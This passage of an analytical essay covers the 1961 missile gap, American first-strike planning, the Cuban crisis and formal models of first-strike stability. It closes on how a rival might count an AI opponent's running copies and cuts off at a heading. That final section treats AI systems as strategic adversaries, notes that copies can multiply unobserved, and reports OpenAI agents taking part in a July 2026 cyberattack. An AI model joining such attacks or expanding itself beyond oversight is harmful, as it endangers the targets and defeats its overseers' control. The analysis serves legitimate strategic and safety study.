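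The brief surviving record contains no comment from Kennedy on this advice, but it shows that he wanted to know how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. A week later General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that alert crews could fire fuelled missiles in 5 to 10 minutes and unfuelled ones in 15 to 30, while crews on routine standby might need three hours.

These times mattered to Kaysen's plan because the last bomb could fall 15 minutes after the first. Soviet crews with fuelled missiles could have fired in that interval, while crews on routine standby would not have had time. Crews could not keep the SS-6 fuelled for long, but they would have had strong reason to fuel it in a war over Berlin.

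Lemnitzer answered the wider criticisms on 11 October. He thought SIOP-62 was far better than any earlier plan. He agreed that more flexibility was desirable, but argued that forces unable to survive an attack had to be used quickly. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no smaller alternative to the SIOP. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, since American plans already included an option to pre-empt a Soviet attack.

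Some people inside the White House objected too. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen and the staff member Marcus Raskin later said they had been quite critical of Kaysen. In the WGBH interview, Kaysen insisted that he had wanted to see what such a plan would look like and did not think carrying it out was a good idea. He partly accepted the objection that making a plan is the first step towards using it. But he replied that the government already had a plan for a huge attack, and that having no plan for a small one might make the huge attack more likely. Both points are reasonable, and which risk was greater depends on what Kennedy would have done if his only choices were SIOP-62 and defeat in Berlin.

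Writers disagree about how seriously the administration considered a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that it "strongly considered" one, while Burr writes that the president and key officials "briefly considered" proposals for one, in case the crisis turned violent. Burr's wording better fits the documents he assembled: a staff paper, a summary, a set of questions and a reply that changed nothing. But Kaysen recalled that McNamara later asked his planners for a more careful version, so the idea did not end with Lemnitzer's letter.

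### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from the speech. Gilpatric said the country had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers able to reach the Soviet Union with refuelling, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. The last figure included short-range weapons, since SIOP-62 used only about 2,300 aircraft and missiles.

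His central claim was that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much destructive power as the undamaged Soviet force could deliver by attacking first. He said a Soviet attack would therefore be "an act of self-destruction".

Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. He did not give the number of Soviet missiles or mention satellites, but a Soviet reader could infer from his remark that the United States had a good idea of how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and perhaps of where they were.

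Gilpatric explained the speech's purposes in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). The administration wanted to convince the Soviet Union that it would meet any threat to Berlin, and it wanted NATO allies to build up their conventional forces so that the alliance would not have to rely on an immediate nuclear response. Kennedy read the text in advance, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes. Gilpatric then went straight to Europe, where he found the published figures made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

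Khrushchev had already dropped his December deadline on 17 October, so the speech did not force him to. American officials had also hinted at the balance before. Gilpatric told WGBH that he, McNamara and Paul Nitze had been making the point in speeches since McNamara's briefing to reporters in February.

Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. A private message would have spared him public humiliation and might have warned him about Berlin just as effectively, but it would not have helped persuade the allies.

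Gilpatric described a force for retaliation, but the same facts could frighten Soviet leaders. If the American weapons left after a Soviet attack matched the whole Soviet force, the United States had far more than that available for a first strike. McRae and colleagues had called this kind of lopsided balance unstable in 1958.

### A smaller threat but just as many missiles

The new count had less effect on American purchases than some officials wanted. Kaysen and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued that McNamara's proposal for 1,000 Minutemen and 36 Polaris submarines was at least twice as large as necessary. They thought five or six hundred missiles and half to two-thirds of the proposed submarines would be enough, partly because the lower Soviet count left fewer targets, but Kennedy sided with McNamara.

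Naftali reports that officials came to worry less about a direct Soviet attack and more about subversion in poorer countries. In early 1962 the administration set up a special group on counterinsurgency, and it continued to build up conventional forces.

### The missiles in Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Historians have offered several explanations, and most accept that he had more than one reason.

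Naftali argues that after Khrushchev's bluff was exposed, he still felt he had to deter the United States but could no longer do it by boasting about missiles, so he put pressure on it around the world. Naftali believes the Cuban missile crisis was the result. In Naftali's spoken paraphrase of records released around 2003, Khrushchev told the Presidium that war was now possible and that the Americans were going to do what the Soviets had been doing, which was to use military strength to scare an opponent into concessions.

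Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* links the exposed balance more directly to the missiles in Cuba. American boasts, and hints that Washington might use nuclear weapons first, stung Khrushchev into looking for a quick remedy. He could not wait a decade for enough ICBMs, but the Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles, which could reach most of the United States from Cuba. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky supported placing them there, while Khrushchev's old colleague Anastas Mikoyan expected trouble from Washington.

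This account explains the choice of weapon well, but it is less clear how much the exposure of Khrushchev's bluff mattered compared with the imbalance itself. Even if Gilpatric had never spoken, Khrushchev would have had few ICBMs in 1962, and medium-range missiles in Cuba would have strengthened him. The exposure may have mattered because the bluff had stood in for real missiles, and he needed a replacement once it failed. The decision came a few months after the speech, which fits this explanation but does not prove that the speech caused the decision.

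The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey became operational shortly before Khrushchev proposed putting missiles in Cuba, which suggests that he was responding to the imbalance rather than to the speech. Schwarz cites the historians Sheldon Stern and Philip Nash for the view that the Jupiters were a key reason for the proposal. He also notes that a memorandum from Senator Claiborne Pell, which reached Kennedy in May 1961, had drawn the parallel between American missiles near the Soviet Union and Soviet missiles in Cuba. Missiles in Cuba would have let Khrushchev answer the Jupiters in kind.

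The second explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. The CIA had landed an army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Khrushchev later said that he had acted to prevent another invasion. He had some reason to fear one. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992) reprinted an essay by James Hershberg on whether Kennedy was planning a military strike against Cuba before anyone found the missiles. Khrushchev's statements are weak evidence, though, because defending an ally sounded better than making up for a shortage of ICBMs. Protecting the island also did not obviously require missiles that could reach distant American cities, since Soviet troops would have made an invasion nearly as dangerous.

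The third explanation is Berlin. Khrushchev had failed to get his treaty, and many American officials feared that a stronger nuclear position might help him try again. Gilpatric said in his interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he did not regard the missiles as a major strategic move but thought they would greatly complicate American policy on NATO and Berlin. His view is good evidence of what worried Washington, but much weaker evidence of what Khrushchev intended.

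The same missiles could serve all three purposes, so their arrival cannot show which one mattered most. The shortage of ICBMs best explains why Khrushchev sent missiles and not just soldiers, and the threat to Cuba helps explain why the Cuban government accepted them. The Berlin explanation has the least direct support in these records, though it would fit Khrushchev's demands since 1958.

### Why neither side attacked

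Neither government's restraint in 1961 proves that it would never have struck first. Kaysen designed his plan in case of a major defeat on the ground in Europe, and no fighting broke out there. Kennedy's questions show that he wanted to understand the option, but the short record of his meeting with Power does not show whether he would have used it. There may also have been discussions that no one recorded.

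Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, found strong evidence in declassified records that American commanders intended to attack Soviet nuclear forces pre-emptively, but left open whether civilian leaders would have given the order. He also reported that Soviet doctrine called for pre-emption until at least 1968–69. This is consistent with Naftali's finding that Soviet leaders were not seeking a first-strike capability, since a government that does not want to start a war may still plan to fire first if it thinks the enemy is about to attack.

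Soviet restraint is easy to explain, since Soviet leaders knew they could not disarm the United States and a first strike would have brought an overwhelming reply. American restraint is more informative because the balance so strongly favoured the United States. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's later estimate that during the Cuban crisis the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 "truly strategic weapons" to America's roughly 2,000. Kissinger must have left out many Soviet bombers, since Kaysen had counted about 120 heavy ones, but the United States was far ahead on any count.

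Kennedy and his advisers still did not act as if they could attack safely. On 20 October 1962, according to minutes published by the JFK Library, the president asked Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how many of the missiles in Cuba an air strike could destroy. Taylor said he did not share McNamara's fear that using nuclear weapons in Cuba would lead to their use against the United States. Rusk asked whether they dared to attack missile sites that were already operational. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, nobody knew the exact number of sites or whether the warheads had arrived, and a failed strike might have brought a Soviet response in Berlin.

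The next day General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the attack, told Kennedy that his aircraft would fly hundreds of sorties on the first day. McNamara's notes of the briefing, described by the National Security Archive (2024), record that Sweeney could not guarantee destroying every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Sweeney's targets were on one island near Florida that reconnaissance aircraft could easily reach, while Kaysen's raid would have had to hit 88 aim points across the Soviet Union, which only satellites could photograph.

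## What formal models say about wrong beliefs

Between June and September 1961, the American estimate of the Soviet missile force fell from 50–100 ICBMs to 10–25 launchers, although the force itself barely changed. American officials became less afraid of a Soviet surprise attack, and a few became more interested in an American one. Formal models of surprise attack help explain how the same correction could have both effects, as long as it is clear whose estimates go into them.

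### One index, two sets of estimates

In 1989 two RAND analysts, Glenn Kent and David Thaler, proposed a numerical index of stability in *First-Strike Stability*. For each superpower, it compares the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and absorbing the other's attack. They defined the cost of a nuclear exchange to one side as:

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage)

In Kent and Thaler's model, a side's cost is the damage it suffers plus 0.3 times the damage it fails to inflict. Damage means the share of a country's population, industry, leadership and other valued assets that the exchange destroys. The weight is only 0.3 because Kent and Thaler assumed that a government cares more about limiting its own losses than about increasing the enemy's. If each side loses 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

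The index multiplies two ratios:

index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

An index of 1 means that neither side can lower its cost by striking first, and an index of 0 means that at least one side could avoid all cost by doing so. Kent and Thaler used the index mainly to compare alternative forces and attached little meaning to its absolute level.

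Each ratio is also the probability of attack above which striking first has a lower expected cost than waiting. Waiting has no cost if no attack comes, so its expected cost is the probability a side assigns to an attack times the cost of going second. With a ratio of 0.5, a side would have to think an attack more likely than not before striking first made sense on this measure.

Kent and Thaler treated the index as a single number that applied to both superpowers, which works only if both would put the same damage figures into it. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines stability as a condition in which neither government, in a crisis, sees its opponent as having a reason to attack first. Those perceptions depend on estimates, which may differ between the two governments. Kent classed incorrect information separately, under crisis instability, which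 he did not think anyone could quantify. But a wrong missile count is hard to keep separate, because it changes every damage figure in the formula.

This example returns to North and South and uses invented damage figures. North has a small force, which South either counts correctly or believes is large enough to destroy most of South's bases in a surprise attack.

| | South counts correctly | South overcounts |
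|---|---|---|
| Damage if South strikes first | South 2%, North 80% | South 60%, North 80% |
| Damage if North strikes first | South 10%, North 80% | South 80%, North 20% |
| South's ratio | 0.08 ÷ 0.16 = 0.50 | 0.66 ÷ 1.04 = 0.63 |
| North's ratio | 1.07 ÷ 1.09 = 0.98 | 0.26 ÷ 0.92 = 0.28 |
| Index | 0.49 | 0.18 |

If North knows its own force and South's, it will use the left-hand column, where it would gain almost nothing by striking first. South, using the right-hand column, will conclude that North would strike if it thought a Southern attack even 30 percent likely. The two governments calculate different indexes, 0.49 and 0.18, for the same weapons.

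Missile defences can make the result even more sensitive to a wrong count. In one of Kent's examples, each side could intercept 3,800 warheads, and a Soviet first strike would leave the United States with exactly 3,800, so none would get through. If Soviet planners had failed to count 500 American warheads at sea, 500 would get through when they expected none. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences would generally erode stability, though they were worried about the incentives such defences create, not about errors in the count.

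### Fear of an attack and hope of disarming the enemy

In the table, overcounting North's weapons has two opposing effects on South's calculation. North's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.28, so South has more reason to expect an attack. But South no longer expects to destroy most of North's weapons, so its own ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and it needs to be surer that an attack is coming before it strikes first.

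The chance of disarming an opponent falls quickly as the number of its launchers grows. Suppose a country can attack 60 launchers at once and destroys each with probability 0.9. If the opponent has four, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66 percent. If it has 25, the chance is only 7 percent. If it has 200, the attacker expects to destroy 54 and leave about 146. A government that believes its opponent has 200 launchers has no reason to plan such an attack, but one that knows there are four may be tempted, as Kaysen's plan during the Berlin crisis of 1961 showed.

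So belief in the missile gap may have given the Soviet Union some protection. Kent's group found a similar result in its arms control work but chose not to emphasise it. Some kinds of cheating on a missile treaty could improve stability, because neither side could hit missiles it could not locate. This works only if each side knows that the other has hidden missiles. The Soviet Union had few, if any, in 1960, but as long as American officials believed they existed, they could be discouraged from attacking just as well.

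The same belief made Americans more afraid of a Soviet attack. In the models, either effect can be greater, depending partly on how well the side with the wrong count has protected its own weapons. If South's bombers were in shelters strong enough to survive an attack by the larger force, overcounting North would hardly increase South's fear but would still discourage South from attacking. If the bombers were in the open, the added fear could easily outweigh the discouragement.

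Overcounting can also increase the wish to strike first, because an attacker is most tempted by an opponent with enough weapons to be worth destroying but few enough that a first strike could destroy them. If North's real force could do only 3 percent damage by going first, South's true ratio would be 0.08 ÷ 0.09, or 0.89, and South would have little reason to attack. If South overcounted North's force, it would calculate a ratio of 0.63 instead, and striking first would look more attractive.

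### A wrong average and a wide range

The forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was far too high on average, and its range was far too narrow. These two errors affect decisions differently.

The earlier example of 50 bases, where each Soviet missile has an even chance of destroying its target, shows the effect of a wide range. If South knows that North has 100 missiles, it expects 12.5 bases to survive. If South instead thinks North is equally likely to have no missiles or 200, the average is still 100, but the expected number of surviving bases rises to 26.6. All 50 survive if North has no missiles, and about three are expected to survive if it has 200.

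The average number of surviving bases rises because the first missiles do the most damage. The first hundred destroy 37.5 bases, while the second hundred destroy only about nine more. South therefore gains more from the chance that North has no missiles than it loses from the chance that North has 200. But a planner who prepares for the worst plausible case assumes that only three bases survive and may report a disaster.

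Three is a sensible number to plan for when deciding whether to build shelters, since they take years to build and do little harm if they prove unnecessary. But it is a bad number to use when a leader has to decide during a false alarm whether to strike first, because it leaves out the even chance that there is nothing to fear. The average is not much better, because in a crisis the leader needs to know how likely the surviving force is to be too small. If South needs ten bases to retaliate effectively, an average of 26.6 would seem ample, but South has a 50 percent chance of falling well short. If the count were known to be 100, South would be left with 12.5 bases on average, which is probably enough.

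If the agencies had given a range from almost nothing to 200 in February 1960, SAC would still have had to plan for the same worst case, but Eisenhower would have seen that the danger might not exist. Symington could still have quoted the top of the range.

Uncertainty does not necessarily discourage an attacker. Suppose the country that can attack 60 launchers thinks its opponent is equally likely to have four or 25. Its chance of destroying them all is 66 percent if there are four and 7 percent if there are 25, for an average of about 36 percent. If it knew the opponent had 14 or 15, the chance would be a little over 20 percent. Whether an ambiguous count makes an opponent cautious therefore depends partly on how the opponent sees its chances at the low end of the range.

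An error of a given size also matters more when both forces are small. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). He considered a treaty limiting missile numbers, starting from the number a country would need after an enemy strike, and warned that this approach could reverse the conclusion of ordinary disarmament reasoning.

A hidden force matters more when both sides have few missiles. Suppose every missile stands alone and has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. A first strike then leaves the victim with an average of 100 missiles if each side has 200, and ten if a treaty limits each side to 20. If the attacker secretly has 80 more than the victim thinks, the victim keeps 80 at the higher level but fewer than one at the lower.

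Kent and colleagues concluded that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability by itself and may reduce it, because the type of weapon and its basing matter more. They wanted any cuts to come with better-protected basing, which in the example would also reduce the harm from a wrong count.

### Schelling's burglar

Kent recommended that both superpowers put more bombers and submarines on alert early in a crisis. This improves stability on his index, because forces on alert are harder to destroy and the other side gains less by attacking them. But the other side may mistake the alert for preparation to attack, and the index has no term for that risk.

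In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to model this kind of fear. In the version in his book, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either may then fire in self-defence, even though the other would have fired only for the same reason.

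Schelling wanted to know whether rational calculation could turn a small initial fear into a large one, as in the "multiplier" of Keynesian economics, in which he had trained. He first tried adding up the layers. Let P₁ be the chance that the other side really prefers to attack, P₂ the chance that it thinks we do, P₃ the chance that it thinks we think it does, and so on. The chance of an attack is then:

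1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

With a 5 percent chance at every layer, five layers give a total of about 23 percent and twenty give 64 percent. Schelling rejected this approach, although the rising total resembles the explosion of fear that people worry about. The approach has no rule for deriving each probability from the previous ones, so someone has to guess each one separately, and the total depends on how many guesses that person makes before stopping.

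Schelling's next model was more precise. Each side chooses whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start is worth 0. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Both therefore prefer peace, and would choose it if each were sure the other would not attack. But each also has some chance of attacking even after deciding not to, through irrationality, a mistake or an accident. Schelling assumed that both sides know both chances.

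He expected fear to add gradually to the chances of an unintended attack, but it does not. Either both sides decide not to attack or both decide to attack. With his payoffs, both decide to attack once either side's chance of an unintended attack passes one-half. At 40 percent on each side, a war by mistake is more likely than not, but neither side adds to the danger by attacking out of fear. If one side's chance is 51 percent, the other does better by attacking. The first side can work this out, so it attacks as well.

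The threshold depends on the payoffs, which depend on how many missiles South thinks North has. If South thinks North's missiles would destroy almost all of South's bases, it may value being the victim at −2 instead of −0.5, which lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 20 percent. But if South also thinks North has too many missiles to disarm, it may value attacking alone at 0, the same as a war that both start. The threshold then rises back to 33 percent. Here too, fear lowers the threshold and lost hope raises it, and with these numbers fear has the larger effect.

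The model's main limitation is its assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs and chance of attacking by mistake. In 1960 the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and Soviet leaders may not have known how wrong American estimates were. If South has overcounted North's forces, North can assume that its weak force frightens no one and fail to notice how close South is to its threshold.

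Schelling also modelled rational players. He allowed that people might "vaguely think they perceive" an explosive situation and respond by attacking, even if their reasoning was wrong. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, focused on human decisions, including what happens when a leader comes to believe that the enemy is almost certain to strike first. Such a leader may attack at force levels that count as stable on the index.

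### When fear makes a rival back down

Expecting trouble from an opponent can also make a government more cautious. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2016) presents a bargaining model in which either reaction can occur. Two players share a resource, and each can challenge the existing arrangement. A challenge commits the player to start a conflict unless the other gives way. Neither player knows exactly how much the other would dislike making a challenge.

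If striking first gives a large advantage and conflict is not too harmful, each player becomes more likely to challenge the other when it expects a challenge. This resembles Schelling's burglar example. If conflict is very harmful, or if striking first brings little advantage, a player that expects a challenge becomes less likely to make its own. This is more like the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve.

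In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a higher cost of conflict also makes the players more hawkish, because challenges are more attractive when the other player has more to lose by refusing to give way. A high American estimate of Soviet missiles would have led American leaders to expect greater losses in a war over Berlin, and so might have made demands there more attractive to Khrushchev. But his bluff needs a different model, because his opponents were uncertain about how many weapons he had, while the players in this one are uncertain about the cost of making a challenge.

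### Ambiguous strength and inspection

In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström considered a weaker country that may have dangerous weapons and can refuse inspections. A country without the weapons may gain by refusing, because a stronger opponent then cannot tell it apart from one that has them.

For instance, suppose the stronger country gains 1 by attacking an unarmed opponent and loses 9 by attacking an armed one. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that the opponent is armed is below 10 percent. An unarmed opponent is therefore safe while the stronger country thinks that chance is 20 percent, but not once inspectors prove that it has no weapons.

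The problem with this strategy is that a country with weapons would want its opponent to know about them, so it should welcome the inspectors. Refusing would then reveal that a country had no weapons. Ambiguity can last only if armed countries have their own reasons for refusing.

Inspectors who count weapons may also learn where they are, which can make a first strike more effective. Suppose South can attack up to 60 launchers and has a 0.9 chance of destroying each one it attacks. If North has 20 launchers and South knows the locations of only five, South expects 15 or 16 to survive. Once inspectors have located all 20, South expects only two to survive and has a 12 percent chance of destroying them all. If North had 200 launchers, about 146 would survive even if inspectors had located every one, because South could attack only 60.

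The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this dilemma helps explain why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers that country. Judging by the numbers above, the dilemma seems worst for the weaker side. McRae and colleagues, who designed their 1958 test of stability to judge inspection proposals, had already noticed the danger of revealing too much.

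The Soviet Union was the weaker side, and its secrecy fits both explanations, since it protected the country by hiding both how few launchers it had and where they were. CORONA satellite photographs removed both protections without Soviet consent. They showed Americans that their fear was mistaken, but also gave SAC a list of targets.

The ambiguity model leaves out much of the harm that secrecy did to the Soviet Union. In the model, the stronger country can only attack or hold back, so doubt about the weaker country's weapons does the weaker country no harm as long as it prevents an attack. The United States could build more missiles too, and it did. The inspection problem also depends on the type of weapon. Inspectors who counted missile submarines in port would learn little about where to find them at sea, so a government with such submarines could disclose their number with less risk.

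### Opponents that nobody has seen

All these models assume that everyone knows who the players are, even if not everyone agrees on what weapons they have. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995) extended the index to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form, but it still began with a list of countries. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) asks what happens when nobody can be sure the list is complete.

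Dam starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, which a Chinese science fiction novel made famous. According to this argument, a civilisation that detects another should strike at once, before the other can. Dam examined sixteen treatments of this choice. Ten assume a known set of players, and the other six allow for unobserved players only in informal arguments, simulations, or games in which attacks and replies arrive instantly.

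In Dam's model, an agent has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent wants to survive as long as possible. Unobserved agents may attack it, help it or strike the agent it has located, possibly in response to its choice.

One example has a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. The deciding agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through any quiet step, each attack by the aggressor has a 99 percent chance of destroying it, and its own strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying the aggressor. The agent counts how many steps it can expect to reach:

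1. It is present at the start, which counts as 1.
2. It reaches the next step with probability 0.9, whatever it does.
3. If it has struck the aggressor, it reaches the third step with probability of about 0.73. If it has done nothing, the probability is less than 0.01.

Striking therefore gives 2.63 expected steps, against 1.91 for doing nothing, an advantage of 0.722. Without unobserved agents, the choice is obvious.

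An unobserved agent may destroy the aggressor before it can attack, then help the deciding agent if that agent held back or attack it if it struck. If this is certain to happen, striking gives the deciding agent 1.9 steps, 0.9 fewer than the 2.8 it gets by holding back. Without the unobserved agent, striking gives 0.722 more steps than holding back. The advantage of striking therefore disappears when the probability of such an agent reaches 0.722 ÷ (0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

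Dam proves that some threshold of this kind exists for every choice, unless the agent knows that all the other options would destroy it. If the agent's probability that an unobserved agent will act is below the threshold, the choice that looks best without such agents remains best, whatever else the agent believes. Above the threshold, some belief about the unobserved agents would make another choice best. Without further assumptions, the threshold is always below one-half. For striking or doing neither, it also falls towards zero as the agent looks further ahead, because unobserved agents have more time to help or attack. In the example, the threshold is 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over 200.

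Striking is not always wrong when the chance of an unobserved agent acting is above 44.5 percent. The belief that reverses the choice is strange, because it holds that an unseen stranger would almost always reward restraint and punish a strike. Someone who expects unobserved agents to behave much the same either way could still prefer to strike. Dam shows that an argument for striking first must include either an assumption about how those agents would behave or a low enough probability that they will act.

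The United States and the Soviet Union each knew the other existed, so the missile gap was mostly a mistake about a known opponent's weapons. The closest parallel to Dam's unobserved agent is a hidden launcher of the kind General Power suspected, if its crew would fire only after an American attack. Nobody would expect such a launcher to help the United States, but Dam finds that the threshold for a strike stays below one-half even when no unobserved agent would help and the deciding agent knows everything about the one it has located.

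## Counting an AI opponent's copies

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which any suitable computer can load and run. A copy is one running instance of the model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. Most published counts cover "agents", copies that use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision.

A company that runs its own model can look up the number of copies in its records, but a foreign government, a competing company or another AI system has to estimate it from the hardware. Air Force analysts estimated the number of Bison bombers in much the same way, from the floor space at the Fili plant.

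### What the hardware allows

The available hardware sets an upper limit:

copies ≤ chips × copies per chip

The chips are processors built to train and run AI models. Their memory has to hold the weights and a record of every task in progress. Copies can share one set of weights, so the number of copies per chip depends mostly on the size of the model, the length of the tasks and how fast each copy has to work.

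If a rival believes that a developer has 10,000 to 20,000 chips and that each chip can run 4 to 40 copies, its estimate of the maximum number of copies ranges from 40,000 to 800,000, a twentyfold range. In August 1960, by comparison, the highest American forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was about four times the lowest.

A better count of the chips would help only a little. If the rival knew there were exactly 15,000 chips, the range would still run from 60,000 to 600,000 copies. If it learned instead that each chip ran 12 copies, the range would shrink to between 120,000 and 240,000. But the number of copies per chip depends on software and settings inside the building, which are much harder to discover than the chips.

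Published estimates are based on real hardware and disagree even more. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce part that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. From projected shipments for 2025 through 2027, they calculated how many chips could be built and how many agents those chips could run. They got tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. The choice of model alone can therefore change the answer more than tenfold on the same hardware. They also warned that slow data-centre construction could delay when the chips come into use.

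A year earlier, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) had estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could run tens of millions of "digital workers" on its own, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They called the calculation speculative. A few months later, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, put the total for the whole world at only 6.8 million.

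Both figures could be defensible because they measure different things. One of the website's methods divides the revenue of the big AI services, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of running one digital employee. That gives the number of copies customers are paying for, which can be far below the number the hardware could run. The website also assumes that a digital employee works 40 hours a week and produces 57.6 million tokens (pieces of words) a month, or 100 tokens a second during those hours. If an employee needed to produce only ten a second, the same output would count as the work of ten times as many employees.

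Speed complicates forecasts in the same way. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing resources. If the company slowed the copies to human speed, the same chips might run about 50 million. A rival's impression of the same force would depend heavily on which count it heard.

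### Counting chips from outside

Counting chips is the part of the calculation most like counting missiles. Large data centres need big buildings, heavy electrical connections and extensive cooling equipment, all of which a satellite can photograph. An analyst who can estimate a site's power supply can then estimate its number of chips. If a site can draw 30 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site can power 10,000 to 20,000 chips. A range like the one in the example might come from this kind of estimate.

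Such a calculation gives the number of chips a building could hold. The building may be half empty, or its chips may be older and slower or not yet connected to power. Air Force analysts similarly overestimated the Fili plant's output by assuming that it was working at full capacity.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the estimates draw on the developers' disclosures of power capacity where they exist, along with financial filings and outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI converts every type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion is based on the chips' rated speeds. Two fleets with the same total rated speed can run different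 numbers of copies, because one may have more memory.

It is also hard to tell whose copies a data centre is running. A Soviet launch complex held Soviet missiles, but virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A satellite photograph can help identify a data centre's owner, but it can't show which customer has rented the machines in a given week.

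The uncertainty is large even for people who study the subject full time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* acknowledged having no great estimate for each of the five richest developers, but said that most of the world's AI computing power probably went to other users. If so, attributing a country's whole stock of chips to its leading developer would greatly overestimate that developer's number of copies.

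Staff numbers can't substitute for a count of copies, because one person can run many copies. OpenAI reports that its researchers often use coding agents in several sessions at once. By contrast, Roland Inlow argued in 1960 that 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

### Copies that start in minutes

Soviet launch complexes took so long to build that a photograph of the launchers stayed useful for months, and analysts could use a photograph of the building sites to predict roughly what to expect in two years.

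Data centres also take a long time to build, so forecasts of hardware can use the same method. But an operator can start copies in minutes on chips that are already there, and can move chips from one job to another. *Counting AGIs* quotes a passage by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which says that the resources used to train a model can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it. A developer that finished a training run could therefore multiply its copies without adding chips, and nobody looking at the building would notice.

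The Soviet Union would have needed years to build all the missiles it could produce. An AI opponent may need only minutes to make as many copies as it can run, so a cautious rival has good reason to treat that maximum as the AI's present force. The rival would then always be planning for the worst case, even if the actual number of copies were usually far lower.

### Missing serial numbers

The CIA's economists corrected the estimate of Bison production by reading tail numbers. An outsider cannot count an AI's copies this way, because they all run from the same weights and have no factory serial numbers. The operator's software labels running jobs, but those labels stay in the operator's records.

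The names agents use can mislead. One of the OpenAI agents involved in a cyberattack in July 2026 called itself PHASEONE10841 after its assigned task, which involved a software bug labeled ARV010841. An analyst used to serial numbers might wrongly conclude from the name that there were at least 10,841 such agents. Another agent with the same task later adopted a similar name.

### What a number of copies can do

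The number of missiles was a rough guide to what they could do. Two missiles aimed at different bases threatened about twice as much as one, although RAND's analysts had to allow for accuracy and reliability. It is harder to predict what an AI's copies can do together from their number.

Suppose a copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a hard problem. If 100 copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. But identical copies may all fail for the same reason, and in the extreme case 100 of them do no better than one. With 100 copies, then, the chance of success could be anything from 1 to 63 percent.

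In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that, on the evidence so far, parallel agents are useful for getting through many problems faster, but the benefit of adding more agents to a single hard problem often falls off very quickly and may stop altogether. He says there is less experimental evidence than he would like and that better ways of dividing up the work could change the result. Even if he is right, large numbers of agents could still be dangerous where the work consists of many separate, easier jobs, such as searching thousands of computers for a known weakness.

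### Counts from inside

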